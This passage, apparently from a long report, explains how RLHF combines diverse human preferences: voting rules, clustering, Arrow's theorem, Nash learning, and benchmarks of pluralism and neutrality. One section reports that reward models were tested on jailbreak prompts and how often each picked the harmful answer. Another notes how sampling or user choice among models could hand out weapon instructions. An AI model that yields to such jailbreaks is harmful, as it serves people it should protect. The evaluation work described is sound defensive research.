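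The max-min rule, which MaxMin-RLHF applies, selects the response whose lowest group score is highest. Here that is C, which no group scores below 4. The rule doesn't account for the size of the groups or how much the others lose. C is the worst response for half the population, and it would still win if the 20% were only 0.2%.

Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores, is a compromise between averaging and max-min. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that everyone scores 2 with one that half the population scores 3 and the other half scores 1. Both responses average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In the example above, the products are 0 for A, 63 for B and 80 for C, so C wins. If the developer first raises each score to the power of the group's share of the population,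 B beats C by 5.1 to 4.2.

### Comparing scores across groups

Averaging and max-min both rely on a score of 5 meaning the same thing in every group, which separately trained reward models don't guarantee. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of a group's scores leaves its predictions unchanged. If this shift changes the scores of the 20% to 7, 6 and 10, the lowest scores for A, B and C become 0, 6 and 4. Max-min now picks B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

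Under averaging, multiplying a group's scores by a constant can change the winner, but adding a constant can't, because it raises every response's average equally. If the scores of the 50% group double, A beats B 10.4 to 9.9. In a Bradley-Terry model, the scale depends on how consistently people choose. A group that prefers one response to another 95% of the time gets a gap of 2.9 points, while a group that does so 73% of the time gets a gap of 1. Groups that choose consistently therefore have more influence on the average, even if they don't care more about the outcome.

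A developer could rescale each group's scores so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. In this example, A and B then tie with an average of 0.55. Under max-min, all three responses tie, because each is some group's worst and so has a lowest score of 0.

### How the number of clusters changes the winner

Suppose the developer gives every cluster one equal vote and averages the scores. With three clusters, B wins with 5.7, ahead of C with 4.3 and A with 4. Now suppose the algorithm splits the largest group into three clusters with identical preferences. There are five votes, and A wins:

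$$A: \frac{10+10+10+0+2}{5} = 6.4, \qquad B: \frac{7+7+7+9+1}{5} = 6.2$$

The population is the same, but the largest group now has three votes instead of one. K-means can split a loosely related group this way, which would also change the group-informed consensus scores.

Weighting clusters by size prevents this, since the three parts of the largest group still add up to 50%. But it reduces the smallest group's influence from a third to a fifth, and a group of 1% would have almost none. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people should decide these weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

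Duplicating a cluster doesn't change max-min's choice, but merging clusters can. If the 30% and the 20% share a cluster, their average scores for A, B and C are 0.8, 5.8 and 4.4. Max-min then picks B, the response the 20% like least. A rule meant to protect the worst-off group fails if the clustering hides that group inside a larger one. If the clusters are very fine, however, a single person with their own cluster and scores of 5, 5 and 0 could change the choice from C to B for everyone.

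### What RLHF does when choices are pooled

A developer who pools everyone's choices into one reward model is also applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another candidate response, averaged over the other candidates.

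The proof is short. If the reward model predicted fewer wins for a response than it actually had, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual average win rates are therefore equal:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

Here y′ is a randomly drawn candidate, P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and r is the reward model's score. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

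If everyone in the example always picks the response their group scores higher, 70% prefer A to B, 50% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. Each response's shares add up to 1.2 for A (0.7 + 0.5), 1.1 for B (0.3 + 0.8) and 0.7 for C (0.5 + 0.2). Ordinary RLHF therefore favours A, although B has the higher average score. Every person's choice counts the same, even though the 20% prefer A to B by one point and the 30% prefer B to A by nine.

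If people choose less consistently, as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the 20% pick A over B only 73% of the time, and B wins narrowly, by 1.16 to 1.14. We can infer how strongly people feel from their comparisons only to the extent that they choose less consistently when they care less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. A model trained on all users' pooled choices learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for those who need the money. But the researchers also note that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

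Clustering can help here because it gives the developer information that pooled data lack. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no algorithm can reliably recover a population's average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with only two people and two responses. For example, if both people prefer the first response by 0.4 points, 60% of choices will favour it. The share is almost the same if one person prefers it by 10 points and the other prefers the second response by 1.4, but the average gap is then 4.3 points instead of 0.4. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under certain assumptions about their preferences.

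Each cluster's reward model still pools the cluster members' choices, so it applies the Borda count within the cluster. If the members disagree, the same problems arise there.

### Near-identical responses

The Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. If the developer adds a second version of C with slightly different wording, A's total becomes 1.7 (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5) and B's becomes 1.9 (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8). B now beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

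This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. If the two versions of C each count half, A leads again by 1.2 to 1.1. The developer must then decide when two responses count as similar, and embeddings can place opposite opinions close together.

Developers sometimes replace all the judgments of a pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result: if each comparison has a single rater, RLHF always gives the top rank to any response that beats every other by majority. This is less reassuring if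 the "majority" for each pair is one person, as it was for most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

### Pooling different instructions

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines choices from raters told to pick the more helpful response and raters told to pick the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

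The model trained on helpfulness picked the harmful answer over a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the combined model and 4% for the model trained on harmlessness. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

The researchers then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom 1% of that range. In the more successful version, this reduced the harmful choices from 32% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The method resembles max-min because it penalises a response that would score very low by some of the judgments. It doesn't require anyone to know which rater followed which instruction.

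### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has long dealt with such problems. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain its conditions. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule does all of the following:

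- It turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking.
- It puts A above B whenever everyone does.
- It ranks A against B using only people's preferences between those two.

Arrow proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one individual's preferences always prevail. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the last condition, since adding a copy of C can reverse the order of A and B. Clustering doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to the rankings of three groups as well as to those of three million people.

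However, the theorem leaves several options open. It concerns rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging the groups' scores if those scores are comparable. It also applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. If opinions lie along a single line and everyone prefers responses closer to their own position, majority votes give a consistent order (apart from ties). A developer can also choose responses at random with fixed probabilities, or select several winners. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual solution for rankings is to relax the last condition, which allows many voting rules.

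Those rules can disagree even when everyone's ranking is known. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four people rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | A, by 12 votes to 11 after C is eliminated |
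| Ranked pairs | Start from the majority's preference on each pair, and drop the narrowest if they form a cycle | B |

Voters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine people who rank the options BCA pretend to prefer A to C, C's Borda total falls to 23 and their favourite, B, wins with 24. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive in RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing when there are many possible responses and the result is a scoring function instead of one winner. An individual rater would find it hard to predict the effect of a dishonest answer, but an organised group could still agree to mark down every response that mentions a particular subject.

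Dai and Fleisig also caution against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democratic input is impossible. The conditions a rule should satisfy depend on the decision.

### Proposals for other rules

Since 2024, researchers have tried to choose the voting rule in RLHF deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this by changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. One of its loss functions approximates the Copeland rule, and another approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs of options.

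Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses) that people would prefer at least half the time to any other policy, without using scores. If one response beats every other by majority, the model always gives it. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the model chooses among the three at random.

Halpern and colleagues compare the two methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction the chosen policy achieves. They assume scores run from 0 to 1 and use η for how reliably people's choices follow their scores. When η is large, distortion can reach at least about η for ordinary RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model, but only about η/2 for Nash learning. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee distortion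 below about η/2.

Even so, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, Nash learning will always give that response, just as RLHF does without a penalty. They propose giving each response about as often as it is people's favourite, even when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Their method starts from the fact that the share of people who like a response best can't exceed the share who prefer it to any particular alternative:

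$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Here u_i is the upper limit for response i, and π(y_i) is the probability of giving it. In the three-group example, A's limit is 50% because only half the population prefers it to C. B's limit is 30% because only 30% prefer it to A, and C's is 20% because only 20% prefer it to B. The limits add up to 100%, so the model gives the responses in exactly the right proportions without clustering.

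The match is usually less exact. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee that every group's favourite will appear at more than 2/M of its proper rate, which is a tenth for 20 responses. The researchers also prove that proportionality conflicts with always choosing a response that beats every other by majority.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With RLHF and Nash learning, at least one group's favourite was never recommended. With the new method, every group's favourite appeared at 49% or more of its proper rate on average. However, people preferred the new method's recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The method did worse with a language model answering questions about favourite colours, where the least-served group's favourite appeared at 9% of its proper rate.

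*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work connecting such rules to RLHF is still in preprint and isn't settled practice.

### How the treatment of disagreement affects training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested several of these choices with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases.

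The researchers trained seven open models on different versions of these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. In one experiment, they varied how they handled raters' disagreements about toxicity.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
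| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Part of this difference may be due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses. Majority voting therefore left at most a third as many training labels, and requiring unanimity left far fewer. But averaging also left one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that majority voting discards useful information about how toxic a response is. This doesn't show that keeping minority ratings separate makes a difference, because averaging merges them too.

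The choice of raters had smaller effects than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The groups' ratings differed more than the models trained on them. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

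The rating format also affected the results, with toxicity falling by 0.242 on a five-point scale, 0.225 on a three-point scale, and 0.198 on a yes-or-no scale without neutral answers. When the models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, toxicity fell by 0.159 with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and by 0.020 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

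Members of the same demographic group often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study also measured how toxic the models were but not how satisfied each group was with them, so the rule that reduced toxicity the most could still have served some group badly.

### Keeping several models

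A developer can sometimes avoid choosing a single winner by training a separate model for each group. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use these models, one for each kind of pluralism. The developer can show several responses together (Overton), select the model that best fits a user's stated preference (steerable), or pick a model at random (distributional).

Showing several responses suits public questions, such as whether to make streets car-free. Letting users choose suits matters that mainly affect them, such as the tone of an answer, but the developer still has to pick a default for people who express no preference.

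Social choice theorists use the term "random dictatorship" for picking a model at random, with each model's chance equal to its group's share of the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a strategyproof rule, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But random dictatorship can leave people less satisfied than a fixed choice would. In the three-group example, its average score is 5.5, compared with 6.4 for always giving B. The worst-off group averages 2.3, compared with 4 for always giving C.

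None of these methods works for refusals meant to protect other people. Suppose 70% of the population want a chatbot to refuse instructions for making a weapon, and 30% want it to provide them. Showing both responses provides the instructions. If users can choose a model, anyone who wants the instructions will choose the permissive one. If the system picks a response at random in proportion to support, someone who asks ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting the instructions at least once. The refusal protects people only if every model in the set refuses, so the developer has to make one decision for everyone.

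The best rule for combining the groups may depend on the subject. Judging a response by the bottom of its range of scores, as in the jailbreak experiment, gives a small group nearly a veto. That may be sensible for weapons, but the same rule could let a small group's objections keep information about abortion from everyone who needs it. A developer could use a strict rule for some requests and averaging for others, but would then have to decide which rule applies to which requests. The developer couldn't leave that choice to users, because anyone who wanted weapon instructions would choose the more permissive rule.

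## Testing whether people are represented by the result

However a developer combines the groups, people can judge the result only by reading the trained model's answers. A good average rating can hide a group that the model serves badly, so testers have to identify who holds each view, ask those people whether the model's answers reflect it, and report the results for each group.

Few studies do all of this. Bell and colleagues' survey asked people to judge lists of principles, not a model's answers. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that met their criteria for work on Overton pluralism, in which one answer sets out every reasonable view. All four took a whole population as their reference, rather than particular countries or subgroups.

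### How OvertonBench works

OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to test whether people are represented by the result. They recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific and matched them to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 concern divisive political topics such as tariffs and gun control, and 45 come from PRISM and cover subjects such as religion, family and work (for example, "Is piracy theft?"). Each participant answered three questions and completed three tasks for each.

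1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight language models in random order and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

The adapted Polis method described earlier sorts people into opinion groups based on their votes. A model's answer covers a group if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4. Because the people who hold a view do the rating, an answer gets no credit for mentioning the view in a form they wouldn't accept.

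For model M and question x, coverage is the share of groups that meet this standard:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[\bar{R}_y(M,x) \ge 4\big]$$

Here W(x) is the set of groups found for the question, R̄_y is the average rating from group y, and the bracket again equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. The weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size instead of equally.

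On gun control, the algorithm found six groups. Suppose an answer covers only the 61% of participants who want stricter laws and the 5% who accept some regulation but also affirm the right to own guns. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores on this question, and the other seven models covered none of the groups.

The standard is fairly strict. If 70% of a group rate an answer 5 and 30% rate it 1, the average is 3.8, so the group counts as uncovered even though most of its members feel fully represented.

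### What the eight models covered

The models all date from 2024 or 2025. These are their scores after a regression that adjusts for how difficult each question was.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by group size | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
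| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The mean score over all questions is 0.39, so a typical answer covered about two groups in five. On this measure only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The ranking of the models also depends on the subject: DeepSeek V3 did best on the PRISM questions and worst on the political ones, while o4-mini did best on the political questions and second worst on the others.

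The low scores are only partly due to neglected minorities. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The other seven must often have missed the largest group as well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which would keep a large group's average below 4.

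They also measured the share of groups that at least one of the eight models covered. The score rose to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. So on average, nearly a third of the groups on a question did not find their view in any of the eight answers.

Larger groups gave somewhat higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25 between a group's size and its average rating. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider this relationship weak, and it accounts for about 6% of the variation in average ratings. But averages from very small groups are noisy, which weakens the correlation, so the true disadvantage of holding a rare view could be larger.

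### Viewpoints that rest on one person

The groups reflect some real disagreement, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group but only 49% of those from outside it. The 85% figure covers only groups with at least two members, because nobody votes on their own statement.

Roughly 60 people answered each question. The algorithm found an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others, and the largest group usually contained about half of the people. The remaining 30 or so were split among six or seven smaller groups, averaging between four and five people each. Three of the political questions had 16, 17 and 19 groups.

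Some groups have only one member. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight groups, so both scored 0.5. Weighted by group size, their scores were 0.068 and 0.864, because Claude's four groups contained four of the 59 participants and Llama's contained 51. On a question about gay conversion therapy, Claude covered two of 13 groups and scored 0.154, although those two groups included 82% of the participants. The published figures are consistent with a total of 61 participants, in which case the other 11 groups had one member each.

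A group of one gives very little evidence about how other people with the same view would react. Suppose 40% of the people who hold a view would rate an answer 5 and 60% would rate it 2. The average is 3.2, so overall they don't feel represented. If only one of them takes part, there is a 40% chance that the group counts as covered. The chance is still 35% with three people, and falls to about 0.3% with 30. The opposite error occurs when the one participant dislikes an answer that most people with the same view would accept.

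Across 60 questions and more than 400 groups, many of these errors cancel out, so the scores can still be useful for comparing models. But they can't show whether a model represents a particular small group. The pooled figure of 0.687 is probably too high, because a group counts as covered if any of eight noisy averages reaches 4.

To check whether the choice of 4 mattered, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9. The same three models remained the top three across the whole set of questions, though the order of the others changed more. This check can't detect a problem with the smallest groups, because ratings are whole numbers and the average of one or two ratings can't fall between 3.6 and 4.

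It is also doubtful that every group should be counted. Sorensen and colleagues limited Overton pluralism to reasonable answers, and a group consisting of one participant in 60 could represent more than 4 million American adults or almost nobody. The weighted score gives such groups less influence, but it also changes little when a model ignores a real minority. If a model ignores a group of 5% on every question, the score falls by only 0.05.

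Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model represented everyone. A view held by 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being absent from a random group of 60, and an absent view can't lower the score.

More participants per question would help with all of these problems. To get 20 people on average from a group that makes up 5% of the population, a question needs 400 participants. If each participant answered three questions, covering all 60 questions would take 8,000 people. Alternatively, the study could have kept its 1,208 participants and covered nine questions with about 400 participants each.

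### How the definition of a view changes the score

A researcher can get very different scores by defining the views differently. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapts the OvertonScore to medical dilemmas with two possible choices. Each choice is supported by certain ethical values, and a language model checks whether the explanation under test mentions values on both sides. Coverage averages 0.86, more than twice the figure from OvertonBench. Mentioning two sides is easier than satisfying eight groups, and no doctor or patient had to agree that the explanation represented them, so the higher score doesn't mean that models are better at medicine than politics.

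*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows a similar effect in a single dataset of book reviews. When prompted to write as different people, Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics human reviewers raised. Coverage of whole perspectives, which combine several topics, was considerably lower for every model tested. A model can therefore mention nearly every topic people care about without expressing the combinations of opinions they hold.

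A developer who trains a model to raise its coverage must also make sure the model isn't repeating the same view in different words. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats coverage and distinctness as separate requirements.

### Coverage and neutrality

Governments and companies more often ask for neutral models than for pluralistic ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two goals using an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which people judged how far models' answers leaned towards Democrats or Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, ranked second most slanted in the earlier study.

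Such a pattern is plausible because a bland answer from the middle can seem fair to both parties while representing hardly anyone's opinion. But a correlation across seven models is weak evidence. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear more than a third of the time.

A much larger study suggests that the two goals can be met together. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions about 20 political issues. They define the most neutral answer as the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, after excluding any answer with an alternative that one side likes more and the other likes no less.

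Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. Five current models wrote default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a conclusion that acknowledged the trade-offs. Approval runs from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
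|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer scored only 0.06 lower with each side than an answer written entirely from that side's perspective, and it was the most neutral of the eight answers on 60% of the issues. Participants who thought an answer included their view also tended to call it fair and unbiased. Agreement with one-sided answers could explain part of that link, but people who disagreed with each other approved of the balanced answers almost equally.

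Including the other side lowered approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the opposing argument at all. They criticise the OvertonScore because it always rises as an answer includes more views, even if each addition puts off other readers or makes the answer harder to read. The formula does work this way, but the ratings it uses could still fall if an answer left less room for each person's view.

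The study allows only two sides per issue, which is an important limitation for minorities. Using two sides provides plenty of data, with about 186 ratings for each kind of answer on each issue, but a small group with a third position is merged into one side or the other. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by proportionally representative clustering in future. A group would then need to be large enough to qualify for representation, as in Chen and colleagues' definition of fairness.

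### Using a language model as the judge

Surveying people after every training run is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict how participants rated models' answers to the 15 political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven models' answers, and asked it to predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate than this simple method.

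The judge's reported rank correlation with the human scores is 0.88. This figure comes from replacing one model's human ratings with the judge's at a time and ranking that model against the other seven, which kept their human ratings, so most of the ranking could hardly change. If we rank all eight models by the judge's published scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking and first in the judge's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are also close together, so small errors can change the order.

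Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down candidates before a human study. They report that three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four, while choosing four of the eight at random would get two right on average. The judge was slightly more accurate for some political parties than others, but they found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. They did not report whether it was less accurate for people in small opinion groups, the comparison that matters most for minority views.

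They also used the judge to score three newer models from 2025. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all 11 models. Because the judge had overrated Claude by 0.10, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Stray and colleagues tested models from 2026, but none of those models has an OvertonScore. Their study measured approval from two sides, which is too different from coverage to show whether coverage has improved.

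Other automated tests take the views from texts that people have written. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions, clusters them, and has a model judge which clusters an answer expresses. However, *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread sentences that concede a point before rejecting it. A model with these weaknesses could count "Guns do save some lives, but the law should be stricter" as support for both sides.

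Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, applied this approach to proposed US federal regulations, on which companies, unions and individuals can submit comments. They asked models how a proposed rule should change and compared the suggestions with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched any real comment. Most models agreed least with labour unions, in some cases with only 26% of their claims, while agreement with government commenters was as high as 68%. Telling models to adopt a persona did not remove the skew. A language model decided which claims matched, though it agreed with a human check on 87% of 52 pairs. People who comment on regulations are not a cross-section of the public, but the test can show when a model overlooks an organised group, which an average over all commenters would hide.

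Simulated participants could replace people in a full survey, but they are least reliable at reproducing differences in viewpoint, which the test most needs. Jia and colleagues' personas mostly failed to reproduce the clusters of the people they imitated. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that groups of five language-model agents started discussions with about a third of the diversity found in human citizens' assemblies. A panel with so little disagreement could approve a model's answers because it lacks the people who would object.

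### Where a minority view can disappear

A low rating from a group shows that the model doesn't represent its members, but it doesn't show why. Suppose none of a model's answers express the view of a small religious community. The sample may have included too few members, the clustering may have merged them with other people, or the model may have failed to follow a suitable principle that the developer wrote. Each cause has a different remedy, so a developer needs a measurement at every step.

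| Step | How a minority view can vanish | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling people | Nobody in the sample holds the view, or only one or two people do | The chance of missing a view held by a share p of the population, (1 − p)ⁿ for n people, and a second sample recruited in another way |
| Eliciting viewpoints | None of the available responses expresses it | How often participants report that no response fits their view |
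| Representing viewpoints as data | An embedding places it beside the opposite view, or missing votes make its holders look like moderates | How often a person's nearest neighbours take the opposite stance, and how well the data predict that person's other answers |
| Clustering | Its holders share a centre with a larger group | The distance from each person to their centre, and approval of cluster members' statements in votes that the clustering did not use |
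| Choosing reference preferences | The principle or reward model follows the cluster's majority, or the final list omits the cluster | Members' own ratings of the principle, or the reward model's accuracy for the members it predicts worst |
| Combining the groups | Larger groups outweigh it | Each group's score for the chosen response, compared with its score for its favourite |
| Training the model | The model ignores the principle, or gives only the highest-scoring answer | How often the view appears when the model answers the same prompt many times |
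| Testing the result | An average hides the group, or one person's rating stands for all its members | Separate ratings for each group, with the number of people behind each one |

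## What authority a set of reference preferences has

Even if a developer passes every one of these checks, a user may still ask why the opinions of a thousand strangers should decide what a chatbot tells her. The answer depends on the role the strangers had when they gave their opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

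### Extension, evidence and authority

A rater who extends the designers' judgment tries to answer as the designers would if they had time to consider every case. When the designers think an answer is wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Given that aim, it made sense to hire people who agreed with the researchers, and a representative sample would have served no purpose. One argument for this arrangement is that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. Another is that everyone knows whom to blame if the product does harm. Coyne considers the arrangement suitable for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

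A rater who supplies evidence gives the designers a reason to believe something. Some of what raters judge, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On that question, the judgments of ten pharmacists are better evidence than those of a thousand randomly chosen people, and the size of a cluster is little indication of whether its view is right. Diversity can still help, because people in different situations notice different harms. A wheelchair user may see at once that a suggested walking tour is full of stairs. To find such harms, the designers need a wide range of people, but the sample doesn't have to match the population's proportions.

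Other facts are about opinion itself, such as whether a community finds a word offensive. Here the raters work like a poll, and the developer also wants to know how large each cluster is. Developers usually use a representative sample to find out, but they could also weight a biased sample or ask a few people who know the community well.

A rater with authority gives the designers a reason to act, whether or not the rater's judgment is correct. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A representative sample is essential only when raters exercise this authority. Because they are unelected, they can claim to speak for the public only by resembling it.

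The last column of the table applies these distinctions to clustering.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | What clustering is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Someone has misunderstood the designers | Finding raters who misread the instructions |
| Evidence about an independent fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is mistaken | Finding groups that may have noticed something others missed |
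| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Estimating what the camps are and how large they are |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | A fair rule has to settle the matter | Finding groups that lose again and again |

The last row matters because people have more reason to accept majority rule if they can expect to win on some other question. Suppose a public votes on 20 questions, and 10% of people are in the minority each time. If the minority is a different 10% on each question, a person loses twice on average. If the minority is always the same 10%, they lose all 20 votes. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of how each person voted.

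### Claiming an authority that the raters never had

Some of these roles conflict. A developer can't select raters for agreement with its staff and then claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that a company could shift responsibility in a similar way, by advertising its raters' independence while keeping control of the results. A set of preferences can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

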